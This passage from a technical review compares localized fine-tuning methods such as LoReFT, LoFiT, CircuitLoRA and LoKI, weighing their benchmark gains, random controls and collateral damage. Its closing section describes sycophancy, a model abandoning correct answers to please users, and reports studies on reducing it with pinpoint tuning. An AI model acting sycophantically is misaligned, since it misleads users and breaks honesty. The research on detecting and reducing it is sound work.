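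Planted facts, such as an invented person's birth city, also have unusually few connections to the model's other knowledge, whereas real knowledge of biology supports knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Removing real knowledge will therefore probably cause more collateral damage. This could make it more valuable to know the correct location, or it could mean that no location is safe to change.

Even in a planted model, an answer depends partly on weights outside the known location. The planted weights hold what the model learned about a person, but other weights process the name and turn the result into words. An unlearning method that changes those other weights hasn't necessarily missed its target.

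Random planting also removes patterns that interpretability could use. Guo and colleagues succeeded with natural facts by training the layers where the model looks up facts, but randomly scattered weights do not form such a stage. Lee and colleagues chose to plant facts in 10% of the value vectors partly because this trained the model about as well as updating all its weights. They hoped the results would therefore carry over to ordinary training, but did not test this.

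## Benchmark comparisons of representation fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning is a localized update that freezes all the model's weights and learns a small change to apply to its internal activations on every run. The idea comes from causal interpretability, where activation patching also overwrites activations. But LoReFT, the best-known version, does not use patching to decide where to intervene, and its benchmark results mostly measure whether the model learned a task, not what else changed.

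### How LoReFT changes an activation

*ReFT* (2024) starts from a refined form of patching. Where ordinary patching replaces a whole activation $h$ with another prompt's activation $s$, a distributed interchange intervention replaces only part of it:

$$h + R^\top(Rs - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has $r$ orthonormal rows, which span an $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional activation space. $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ in that subspace, and $Rs$ gives those of $s$. $R^\top$ turns the difference $Rs - Rh$ back into a $d$-dimensional vector. If swapping the coordinates of $h$ for those of $s$ changes the output as predicted, the subspace probably encodes the concept under study.

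LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) needs no second prompt, because it computes the new coordinates from the current activation:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The term $Wh + b$ gives the new coordinates, and subtracting $Rh$ removes the old ones. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ to make the target text more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

In an invented example, $d = 3$, $r = 1$, $R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $W = (0, 0, 0.5)$, $b = 1$ and $h = (1, 0.5, 2)$. The old coordinate along $R$ is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the new one is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so LoReFT adds $R$ once and the activation becomes (1.6, 1.3, 2). A feature along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is orthogonal to $R$, keeps its strength of 0.5. But a feature along the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.6, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Superposition therefore causes the same problem in LoReFT as in weight training.

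The details that LoReFT inherits from interpretability research seem to contribute little to its accuracy. On arithmetic tasks with LLaMA-7B, the full formula averaged 42.6%, compared with 42.9% without the $-Rh$ term and 42.4% without requiring the rows of $R$ to be orthonormal.

### Where LoReFT intervenes, and how many parameters it trains

LoReFT changes activations only at the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. Other tokens, including generated ones, are affected only through attention. *ReFT* tunes the number of positions, the rank and the set of layers on development data. This led to using every layer for the reasoning tasks and layers 3, 9, 18 and 24 for instruction-following. *ReFT* recommends starting with all layers and then removing some. This process uses no causal analysis, so LoReFT's results are evidence about small updates but don't test whether interpretability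 can guide where to make them.

An intervention of rank $r$ on activations of dimension $d$ has $2rd + r$ parameters. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, so a rank-8 intervention has 65,544 parameters, and one at every layer makes about 2.1 million. This matches the 0.031% of the model that *ReFT* reports. LoRA trained 0.826% in the same comparison, about 27 times as many parameters.

That ratio depends heavily on the LoRA configuration. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) applied rank-8 adapters to only the query and value matrices of Llama 2-7B, so LoRA trained 4.19 million parameters, just twice as many as LoReFT.

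### LoReFT's results

| Benchmark and model | LoReFT | LoRA | Full-model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, LLaMA-7B | 80.2% | 74.7% | not included |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6% | 46.9% | not included |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6% | 51.1% | not included |
| Instruction-following, Llama 2-7B (win rate) | 85.6% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.2% | 88.1% | 88.6% |

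LoReFT did better than its rivals on short answers and instruction-following but worse on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of changing the prompt's activations fades over a long answer. The competing scores come from earlier papers, so the methods did not all get the same tuning. However, LoReFT still scored 79.5% on commonsense tasks with the same number of passes through the data as its rivals, so extra training does not explain that result.

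SVAMP, one of the four test sets, is a modest check outside the training distribution because the arithmetic training data contained none of its problems. With LLaMA-7B, LoReFT scored 46.8% on SVAMP and LoRA scored 52.1%. All of these benchmarks test skills that the training was meant to improve, so they do not measure whether it damaged other skills.

A low parameter count does not guarantee low damage, because a small change can release a lot of stored behaviour. In another *ReFT* experiment, a simplified rank-1 intervention with 4,097 parameters, applied to LLaMA-7B at one layer and one token, made the model recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error. The intervention worked at most of the model's layers. Pretraining probably helped, because the same intervention could only reproduce random sequences of up to 128 tokens.

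### LoFiT: choosing attention heads first

LoFiT has a separate first stage that chooses which attention heads to modify. Yin and colleagues multiply each number in every head's output by a trainable factor, $z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z$, and train only these factors on the new task. A penalty keeps most of them small. They then select the heads whose factors $A$ grew largest, usually 3% or 10% of the total. The second stage discards the factors and learns an offset vector $v$ for each selected head, so that $z \leftarrow z + v$.

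This is not causal localization. Like the short probe run in the trials on skills, it finds the heads that training changes most.

The random control is the most useful part of the study. The table shows the published scores averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, with 3% of heads trained in every row. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, MQuAKE tests whether it can infer what follows from a fact changed in the prompt, and CLUTRR tests whether it can infer how two members of a family are related.

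| How the heads were chosen | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.0% | 68.1% | 88.2% |
| Probing whole layers | 43.6% | 72.7% | 85.2% |
| Probing single heads | 56.8% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Largest trained offsets | 49.7% | 71.4% | 88.6% |
| Largest trained factors (LoFiT) | 58.4% | 73.0% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuning the attention heads that LoFiT selects beat fine-tuning random heads by 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but by only 0.5 on CLUTRR. Two other plausible selection methods did worse than random selection on TruthfulQA.

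Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for one task on heads selected for another. This keeps the number of parameters fixed and uses heads known to be trainable, so it tests location more strictly than the random control. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, the task's own heads did better in all three models. Using another task's heads lowered TruthfulQA scores by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B these heads could do worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, the task's own heads were again unnecessary, possibly because the task is easy. The selections for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, while repeating the selection with a new seed gave roughly the same set.

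Location mattered for learning two of the three tasks. This seems at odds with Wang and Veitch's finding that optimized edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at probed ones. In Llama 2-7B, Yin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on TruthfulQA between probed and random heads. The two studies used different models and training losses. LoFiT's main results also average only two seeds, so an unlucky random draw could explain some of the gap.

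### LoFiT against LoRA, and what it preserved

When LoFiT uses 10% of the heads in Llama 2-7B, it trains 96 offsets of 128 numbers each, or 12,288 parameters. Yin and colleagues describe this as 20 to 200 times fewer than competing methods use, but in their table LoRA trained about 340 times as many. If the factors from LoFiT's selection stage are also counted, the ratio falls to about 29.

| Model | LoFiT | LoRA | RED | LoReFT |
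|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 75.9% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 74.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 75.6% | 75.1% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

These are averages over the same three datasets, with two scores for TruthfulQA. RED, which learns a scaling factor and an offset for activations without selecting any location, did about as well as LoFiT. On four commonsense and mathematics datasets, LoFiT scored 1.3 points below LoRA in both Llama models. Localization here trains fewer parameters with little loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't include a full-model update, so it is unknown whether localization beats one.

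Yin and colleagues ran one test of whether LoFiT harms a model's other abilities. After training Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, they evaluated it on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) and on MMLU.

| | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.7% | 76.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| LoFiT | 54.5% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| LoRA | 51.3% | 73.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
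| RED | 54.0% | 74.9% | 63.3% | 35.4% |

LoFiT improved the most on the training task, and its scores on the other tests did not drop. The comparison with RED is especially helpful because the two methods were almost equally reliable, but RED lost about five points on MMLU. However, these results cover only one model and one training task, and there was no run on random heads for comparison.

### One number per head

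Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, train a single number $\beta_h$ for each attention head, without preselecting any, and multiply the head's whole contribution by $1 + \beta_h$. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so the method trains 512 parameters, compared with 106,496 for rank-1 LoRA.

The method compares best with alternatives when data is scarce. Across six text-classification datasets and four models, it averaged 75.0% with 10 training examples, against 68.3% for LoRA and 71.2% for AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the ranks during training. By 100 examples LoRA had caught up (83.1% against 82.7%), and from about 300 examples other methods did better. Oikarinen and colleagues tried full-model training on some datasets and found it considerably worse, but did not publish the scores.

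To check for side effects, Llama-3.2-1B was trained to detect phishing links and then tested on classifying sentiment, news topics and emotions. With 10 examples, every method except head reweighting harmed performance on these other tasks. With 30, most methods got better at detecting phishing links and slightly worse at the other tasks, while head reweighting slightly improved performance on the other tasks.

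The update also helped on other tasks, possibly because it strengthened two heads in layer 15 that appear to help the model learn from examples in the prompt. These heads gained weight on every dataset the researchers examined. Doubling the contribution of just these two heads raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.7%, and switching them off lowered it to 66.8%. All the tests were classification with examples in the prompt, where such heads should help, so they don't show how the update affects open-ended writing or factual knowledge.

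### Comparisons with prompting and full-model training

A developer who only wants a different style or topic may not need to train anything. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and activation methods get Gemma-2 models to work one of 500 concepts into their answers. Many of these researchers also developed LoReFT. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

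Prompting averaged 0.894, LoReFT 0.741 and LoRA 0.615. ReFT-r1, a rank-1 method that also detects the concept, scored 0.543, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the sparse autoencoder result, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. Full-model training scored 0.676, but was tested only on the 2-billion-parameter model and 20 of the concepts. On that model alone, LoReFT averaged 0.712 and prompting 0.715, so LoReFT's lead over full training is small. The relevance and fluency grades detect damage to the answer itself, but not to the model's knowledge, reasoning or safety.

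LoReFT's advantage over LoRA may not extend to activation methods in general. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared rank-8 LoRA with an adapter that shifts activations, using the same 500 concepts but a different grading procedure. LoRA scored higher, 0.914 to 0.867, and the adapter's answers were less relevant.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more broadly in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. The table shows their results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 as changes from the original model on the same 0-to-2 scales. They trained in English and tested outside the training distribution with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

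| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Full-model update | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

In English, LoReFT gained slightly more than the full-model update and did clearly less damage, which supports restricting the update, although the full-model figures cover 13 concepts and the others cover 50. LoReFT and LoRA are harder to rank in English because LoReFT both gained more and lost more. In the other languages, LoRA gained more and lost less, even though it trains weights and LoReFT doesn't.

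Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had worse side effects. Every single-site method intervened at layer 20, following earlier work, so the comparison cannot show whether a better-chosen layer would have helped.

### Training the strength of a single weight component

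An exploratory experiment in 2026 gives interpretability a much larger role. It used parameter decomposition, which rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$. The decomposition is chosen so that only a few pieces matter on any given input, and an automated system labels each piece by the text on which it matters. Fine-tuning then trains only the strengths $m_i$, which start at 1, so it can amplify, weaken or reverse what the model already does but cannot add anything new.

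The goal was to destroy a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt trained the strengths of 16 pieces and often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well, because most of the pieces were labeled as concerning foreign languages in general. Only one was labeled as concerning German alone. Training just that piece's strength reduced German prediction to chance with as few as four tokens of German text, while worsening English prediction by less than 0.1 nats. Rank-1 LoRA adapters on every matrix needed 32 tokens.

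The training mistakenly penalized damage only to English, so the other languages provided an unplanned test of side effects. The single-piece update left French and Spanish almost unchanged, while LoRA usually harmed them. The single-piece update still harmed Italian, and closer analysis suggested that the "German" piece also responds to Italian.

Another run placed a rank-1 LoRA adapter only on the matrix that contains the German piece. It needed less German text than LoRA on every matrix, but it still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so freezing the rest of the network was not enough to protect those languages. The benefit seems to have come from fixing the directions within the matrix. This is more direct evidence for interpretability than the LoReFT or LoFiT comparisons, although it comes from one behaviour in a very small model. The experiment had no full-model update and no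 randomly chosen pieces for comparison, and the decomposition had already used plenty of German text to find and label its pieces. It also had no relearning test, which matters for an ability that depends on a single number.

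## Benchmark comparisons of adapters and masks placed by circuit analysis

Representation fine-tuning methods mostly choose where to intervene by trial and error, although LoFiT selects attention heads with a short training run. Other methods analyse the model first and use the results to place LoRA adapters or a mask that marks which weights training may change. In published comparisons, these methods usually beat ordinary fine-tuning, but most of the comparisons lack some of the controls needed to attribute the improvement to the analysis.

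Choosing which layers to train is an older idea. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied networks that must adapt to data unlike their training data. Developers commonly fine-tune the last few layers of such networks. Across seven real-world tasks, training a well-chosen subset of layers matched or beat the usual approaches. The best subset depended on the kind of shift, and for corrupted images it was the first few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues also proved that in an idealized two-layer network, training the first layer can beat training both. Their explanation is that updating more parameters on a small dataset can erase useful information from pretraining. The kind of shift indicated which layers to train, without any circuit analysis.

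### More adapter capacity where the circuit changes

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits in Pythia-1.4B as it learned five kinds of mathematics problem, such as addition and continuing a number sequence. The connections in the circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Their method, CircuitLoRA, therefore finds the circuit before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and scores each layer by how much its connections changed. It then trains the model again with rank-32 adapters in the five highest-scoring layers and rank-8 adapters in the other 19.

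This avoids the problem with static localization, which did no better than random choice in the earlier trials on skills. The random control places the five larger adapters in randomly chosen layers. The averages below come from the published scores on the five tasks, each a mean over five seeds.

| Run | Weights trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 24.9% |
| Full model | 100% | 91.6% |
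| LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 89.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 everywhere | 1.75% | 92.2% |
| Larger adapters in random layers | 0.72% | 88.6% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 92.6% |

CircuitLoRA beat its random control by 4.0 points, although half of that lead came from number sequences. It also did slightly better than rank-32 LoRA while training less than half as many weights. The full-model run may have been poorly tuned, since rank-32 LoRA beat it on four of the five tasks.

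A larger version of CircuitLoRA averaged 93.4%, compared with 91.5% for its control. The published table lists this version as rank 64 in the five chosen layers and rank 32 in the others. Those ranks cannot be right, because they would require training more weights than rank 32 in every layer, and this version is reported to train fewer. The reported total of 1.42% fits rank 16 in the other layers.

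The random control shows that placement mattered, but it does not show that circuit analysis was needed to find a good placement. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, so a fixed rule that favours those layers might work just as well. The main comparison measures only the mathematics tasks, so it provides no evidence about harm to the model's other abilities.

CircuitLoRA also needs a finished fine-tuning run before it can place the adapters. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a partial solution on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Placing the adapters using the combined circuits of the two simpler operations gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the task's own circuit and 62.3% for random layers. Developers could therefore reuse circuits from simpler tasks, but would still have to fine-tune a model on each of those tasks once.

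### Updating the components behind correct reasoning steps

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapt circuit analysis to long answers by first finding the token where a solution goes wrong. They generate a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, then feed the model increasingly long prefixes of one of them. The pivotal token is the first one that changes whether the model's most likely continuation reaches the right answer. In one problem about absent pupils, continuing "6 girls were absent, but" with "no" led to a wrong answer, while "the" led to the right one.

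The second step learns a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons. For a component with output $h$ and mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, the model uses $(1+m)h$, so a value of 1 doubles the output. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the scores of the desired and undesired tokens, training minimizes

$$-(z_+ - z_-) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term favours components that promote the correct step, and the second keeps their number small. Finally, the method trains only the selected components, for up to 50 gradient steps.

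Prakash and colleagues also ran the last step without the mask, so every component could change. The table shows accuracy gains on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Original accuracy | Share of components selected | Gain, selected components | Gain, all components | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
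| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The mask made almost no difference to accuracy and did not clearly reduce side effects. General scores rose by an average of 0.2 points with the mask and 0.3 without it, across the four models and four scores (two parts of MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA). Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the right token. A simpler rule, which picks the first token where the two solutions differ, gave smaller gains in every model.

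The mask appeared to help once. With the simpler token rule, training all components of Gemma-2-9B lowered its TriviaQA score by 4.0 points, while training only the selected ones lowered it by 0.4. In the other runs, training may have been too short to do much damage that a mask could prevent. The mathematics test is also fairly easy to generalize to, because its problems use the same 100 templates as the full training set.

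### Circuits and neurons for low-resource languages

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, compared circuit heads with random heads on more varied tests of retention. They located a circuit for judging sentiment in Indonesian, then adapted the model to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau with 25 to 100 examples per language.

Circuit-targeted fine-tuning trains only the normalization layers and selected attention heads. To choose the heads, it splits each head's activation into its average over a balanced set of examples and the remainder specific to the current sentence. It then traces the remainder through the network and selects heads whose contributions favour the correct label. In Llama-3.2-1B, the method trained an average of 63 of 512 heads, or 2.4% of the weights.

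The table lists accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B first and Llama-3.2-3B second. The training did not include emotion and topic classification in Indonesian. The near-zero heads moved the output neither toward nor away from the correct sentiment.

| Components trained | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% / 30.1% | 73.5% / 56.0% | 41.3% / 34.5% | 51.3% / 20.0% |
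| Circuit heads | 54.4% / 58.7% | 69.5% / 77.0% | 40.2% / 36.8% | 69.3% / 68.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% / 58.7% | 70.3% / 77.1% | 36.1% / 33.5% | 64.3% / 70.3% |
| Near-zero heads | 50.5% / 58.0% | 65.5% / 76.3% | 39.4% / 30.9% | 58.7% / 45.3% |
| LoRA | 50.3% / 55.1% | 73.0% / 73.1% | 41.1% / 38.2% | 48.5% / 32.4% |
| All weights | 55.3% / 60.1% | 62.4% / 71.5% | 6.1% / 1.0% | 12.2% / 5.0% |

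In the smaller model, the circuit heads scored four to five points higher than random heads on emotion and topic. In the larger model, they scored about three points higher on emotion but slightly lower on topic. The two sets of heads scored nearly the same on the new languages in both models.

The method did find heads that matter. Replacing the circuit heads' activations in the larger model with their averages reduced accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 54%, compared with 4% for random heads. Yet training either set gave the same accuracy in the new languages. As with tracing and model editing, the heads that were important for a behaviour were no better places to train than others.

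The full-model result is less informative because the learning rate was probably too high for full training, which made performance worse on the very tasks being trained. Nur'aini and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and say they did not tune the baselines extensively. Full training raised the smaller model's perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia from 14 to 136. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy in the languages it was trained on from 62.6% to 39.5%.

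Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, select MLP neurons instead. They measure how often each neuron is active on text in each of 12 languages, convert these frequencies into shares $\tilde{p}_k$ that sum to 1, and compute the entropy

$$-\sum_k \tilde{p}_k \log \tilde{p}_k$$

Low entropy means that a neuron is active mainly in a few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Welsh tokens and 10% of the tokens in each of two other languages (invented figures). Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.74, compared with 1.10 for a neuron equally active in all three languages. The method keeps the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, if they are active often enough, and trains all the weights into and out of those assigned to the target language.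 In Llama-3.1-8B, these weights range from 0.18% of the total for Georgian to 0.92% for Welsh.

This method selects neurons by their activity without intervening on them, so it is not causal localization. The 12 languages do not include English, so the entropy doesn't measure whether a "Welsh" neuron is also active on English text.

Even so, the reported results are among the most favourable to choosing weights by interpretability. Training the chosen neurons on up to 100 million tokens per language produced larger average gains in the target languages than full-model training, LoRA or training the same number of random neurons. The average score on general benchmarks fell only from 63.1% to 63.0%. Of the alternatives, only IA³, which rescales activations and trains far fewer parameters, preserved general ability as well.

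However, Gurgurov and colleagues drew the random neurons evenly from all layers, while most of the chosen neurons were in the upper layers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of finding language-specific neurons from that of training upper layers. Drawing random neurons with the same distribution across layers as the chosen ones would separate the two. The full-model baseline was set up more carefully than the one in the Indonesian study, with a learning rate ten times lower than for the chosen neurons to avoid instability.

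### Training the weights that matter least

The methods so far train parts that matter for the target task or that change while the model learns it. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the weights that matter least for general knowledge. It divides each MLP's down-projection into rows, each of which writes one coordinate of the MLP's output. To score the rows, it runs the model on MMLU questions, scales each row's contribution from zero to its normal size, and averages the gradient of the answer's score along the way. It then trains the rows that most often score lowest, taking the same number from every layer. The analysis does not depend on the new task, so a developer needs to run it only once per model.

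Wang, Ping and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to call software functions. LoKI, training 30% of the rows (7% of the model's weights), scored 58.9%, and LoRA scored 58.3%. On six general benchmarks that LoKI had not used to select weights, its scores fell by an average of 1.2% of their original values, while LoRA's fell by 16.1%. But DoRA, a LoRA variant that uses no interpretability, also scored 58.9% and lost only 4.9% on the general benchmarks, so much of LoKI's advantage over LoRA can be achieved without choosing weights by importance. The test did not include full-model fine-tuning.

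In a second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to grade how relevant a text is to a search query on a scale from 1 to 7. The baseline was a version with all weights fine-tuned, released by the dataset's creators. The *LoKI* preprint (2025) reports that LoKI scored 1.0% to 2.5% higher than the baseline on measures of the top search result, and 0.3% to 1.0% lower on measures of the top ten. The six general scores fell by an average of 0.5% with LoKI and 84.1% with full training.

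That second figure probably overstates how much knowledge the full model lost. The full model scored exactly zero on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. CorDA, another method meant to protect general knowledge, produced almost the same scores on all six benchmarks. Both models may have answered every question with a relevance grade. That would still be serious collateral damage, but it would not be the same as forgetting facts. Full training in the Indonesian study could have reduced emotion accuracy to 1% for the same reason.

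LoKI's results suggest that the learning rate matters too. The average loss fell from 8.9% to 0.5% when the share of trained rows rose from 10% to 30%, even though more weights could change. Wang, Ping and colleagues attribute this to the second run's learning rate, which was 0.4 times the first's. A lower rate might also have reduced the damage from full training.

Their ablation compares different ways of choosing 10% of the rows.

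| Rows trained | Average loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores, equal number per layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest scores in the whole model | 30.5% |
| Highest scores in the whole model | 39.0% |

Spreading the update evenly across layers reduced the loss by 21.6 points, while choosing low scores over high ones reduced it by 8.5. A random selection would also be spread roughly evenly and might perform almost as well as LoKI, but the study did not include one as a control.

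The low-scoring rows also affect performance. According to the preprint, setting the lowest-scoring 1% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy on school mathematics from 84.5% to 57.9%. Zeroing the highest-scoring 1% cut it to 15.2%, so the scores do contain information about importance.

A less strict version of this approach penalizes changes instead of forbidding them. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used causal tracing and concluded that pretrained knowledge is mainly in the lower layers of Llama2-7B. They therefore trained LoRA adapters with a fixed penalty schedule that is strongest in the bottom third of the layers, falls through the middle third, and is weak in the top third.

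After training on mathematics, L2-LoRA scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for LoRA and 66.5% for full training. In a separate test with the older Llama-7B, the MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 28.3% with L2-LoRA and to 23.1% with LoRA. Guessing would give 25%, so this model had little measurable knowledge to lose. LoRA had no penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether varying the penalty by layer worked better than a uniform penalty would have.

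### When the two rules disagree

Training weights that matter for the target task should make it easier to learn, but under superposition those weights also serve other purposes. A method can instead train the weights that matter least for other tasks, which should limit damage to those tasks but may make the target task harder to learn. For example, LoKI beat full-model fine-tuning on the top search result when it trained 20% of the rows, but not when it trained 5% or 10%.

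In the tracing results of Zhang, Xie and Zhang, the lower layers of the original model mattered most for both mathematics and general knowledge. The rules therefore select different layers for training, since the first would train the lower layers and the second would protect them.

The second rule worked better in this case. Training the bottom two layers left accuracy on simple word problems at 3.3% and lowered the MMLU score from 44.0% to 40.4%. Training the top two layers raised accuracy on the word problems to 13.4% and barely changed the MMLU score. But this does not show that tracing is needed, because a developer could choose to train the upper layers without it.

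Training the near-zero heads in the Indonesian study gave the opposite result. These heads mattered least for sentiment, yet in the smaller model, training them reduced Indonesian sentiment performance more than training the circuit did, and it improved performance in the new languages less. This shows that freezing a skill's circuit is not enough to protect the skill, but it is not a complete test of the second rule, because heads unimportant for sentiment may be important for other abilities.

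### Controls and baselines

The table gives gains over the original model, except where it names another comparison.

| Method | Weights or components trained | Gain on the target task | Collateral damage | Random control | Tuned full-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLoRA | 0.7% to 1.4% | 68 points; 2 to 4 over random layers | Main comparison has no general tests | Yes, random layers | Full-model run, but no tuning described with the results |
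| Constructive Circuit Amplification | 0.2% to 1.6% of components | 4 to 11 points | Almost none, with or without the mask | None in the main comparison | Closest is the run without a mask |
| Circuit-targeted fine-tuning | 2.4% | 5 points (1B), 29 points (3B) | Up to 4 points on Indonesian sentiment; topic improved | Yes, heads outside the circuit | No, all methods shared one learning rate |
| Language subnetworks | 0.2% to 1% | Largest of the methods compared | 0.1 points | Yes, but not matched by layer | Lower learning rate, no full search |
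| LoKI | 6% to 7% in its largest runs | Search: 1.0% to 2.5% above the full model for the top result | 0.5% to 1.2% average loss | No | No, used a released model |

None of these comparisons combines a random control matched by layer, a tuned full-model run and broad tests of other abilities, so they don't show how much of the reduction in collateral damage comes from restricting the update and how much from a lower learning rate. In the closest test, the unmasked run in the study by Prakash and colleagues, restriction had little benefit after a short, well-targeted update. Longer training might give a different result because it could damage other abilities more.

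The benchmarks also do not distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that has stopped answering in the expected format. Briefly retraining the model on ordinary questions about facts not used in the test would help separate the two. If the scores recovered quickly, the localized update would have protected the model's way of responding more than its knowledge.

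## Tests on conduct: sycophancy, refusal and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's conduct, such as whether it flatters users or refuses dangerous requests. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far check whether an answer is right, but a change in conduct has to hold in situations the training data never covered. This makes generalization hard to separate from collateral damage, because both are changes in behavior on prompts outside the training data and differ only in whether the developer intended them.

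### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. A sycophantic model may give a correct answer and then withdraw it as soon as the user expresses doubt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy typically weakens a model's general ability, and they propose pinpoint tuning instead. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed CLUE.)

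Pinpoint tuning uses path patching to rank attention heads by their effect on sycophancy. The patched-in outputs come from a run in which the model does not give in to the user. Training then updates only the top-ranked heads.

Chen and colleagues found that less than 5% of the model's modules had a large effect on sycophancy. Training only those modules reduced sycophancy more than fine-tuning the full model did, with little or no loss of general ability. As in many of the earlier trials, this comparison depends on how well the full-model run was tuned.

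### Two re-tests

Two 2026 studies used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own methods, with less encouraging results. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, with and without a user's stated view. They compared tuning 32 heads with an older method that doesn't select heads. The older method adds invented user opinions to questions and trains the model to answer correctly regardless. Both runs used LoRA, so neither was a full-model update.

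The models were also tested with a second prompt format, in which they had to predict other responses to the same question. Neither method used this format in training. The flip rate below is how often the user's view changed the model's answer.

| | Pinpoint tuning | Invented opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, trained format | 24% → 3% | 24% → 1% |
| Accuracy with the user's view, trained format | +19 points | +22 points |
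| Flip rate, new format | 27% → 19% | 27% → 2% |
| Accuracy with the user's view, new format | −12 points | +22 points |
| Accuracy without the user's view, new format | −15 points | +6 points |

Pinpoint tuning worked well on the training format, but on the other format it made the model less accurate, even when no user was pushing an opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning so few heads on a single format teaches behaviour that does not transfer. Their evidence is thin, with one training run per method and about 100 test questions. They also did not tune 32 random heads for comparison, so the problem could be the number of heads or which ones were chosen.

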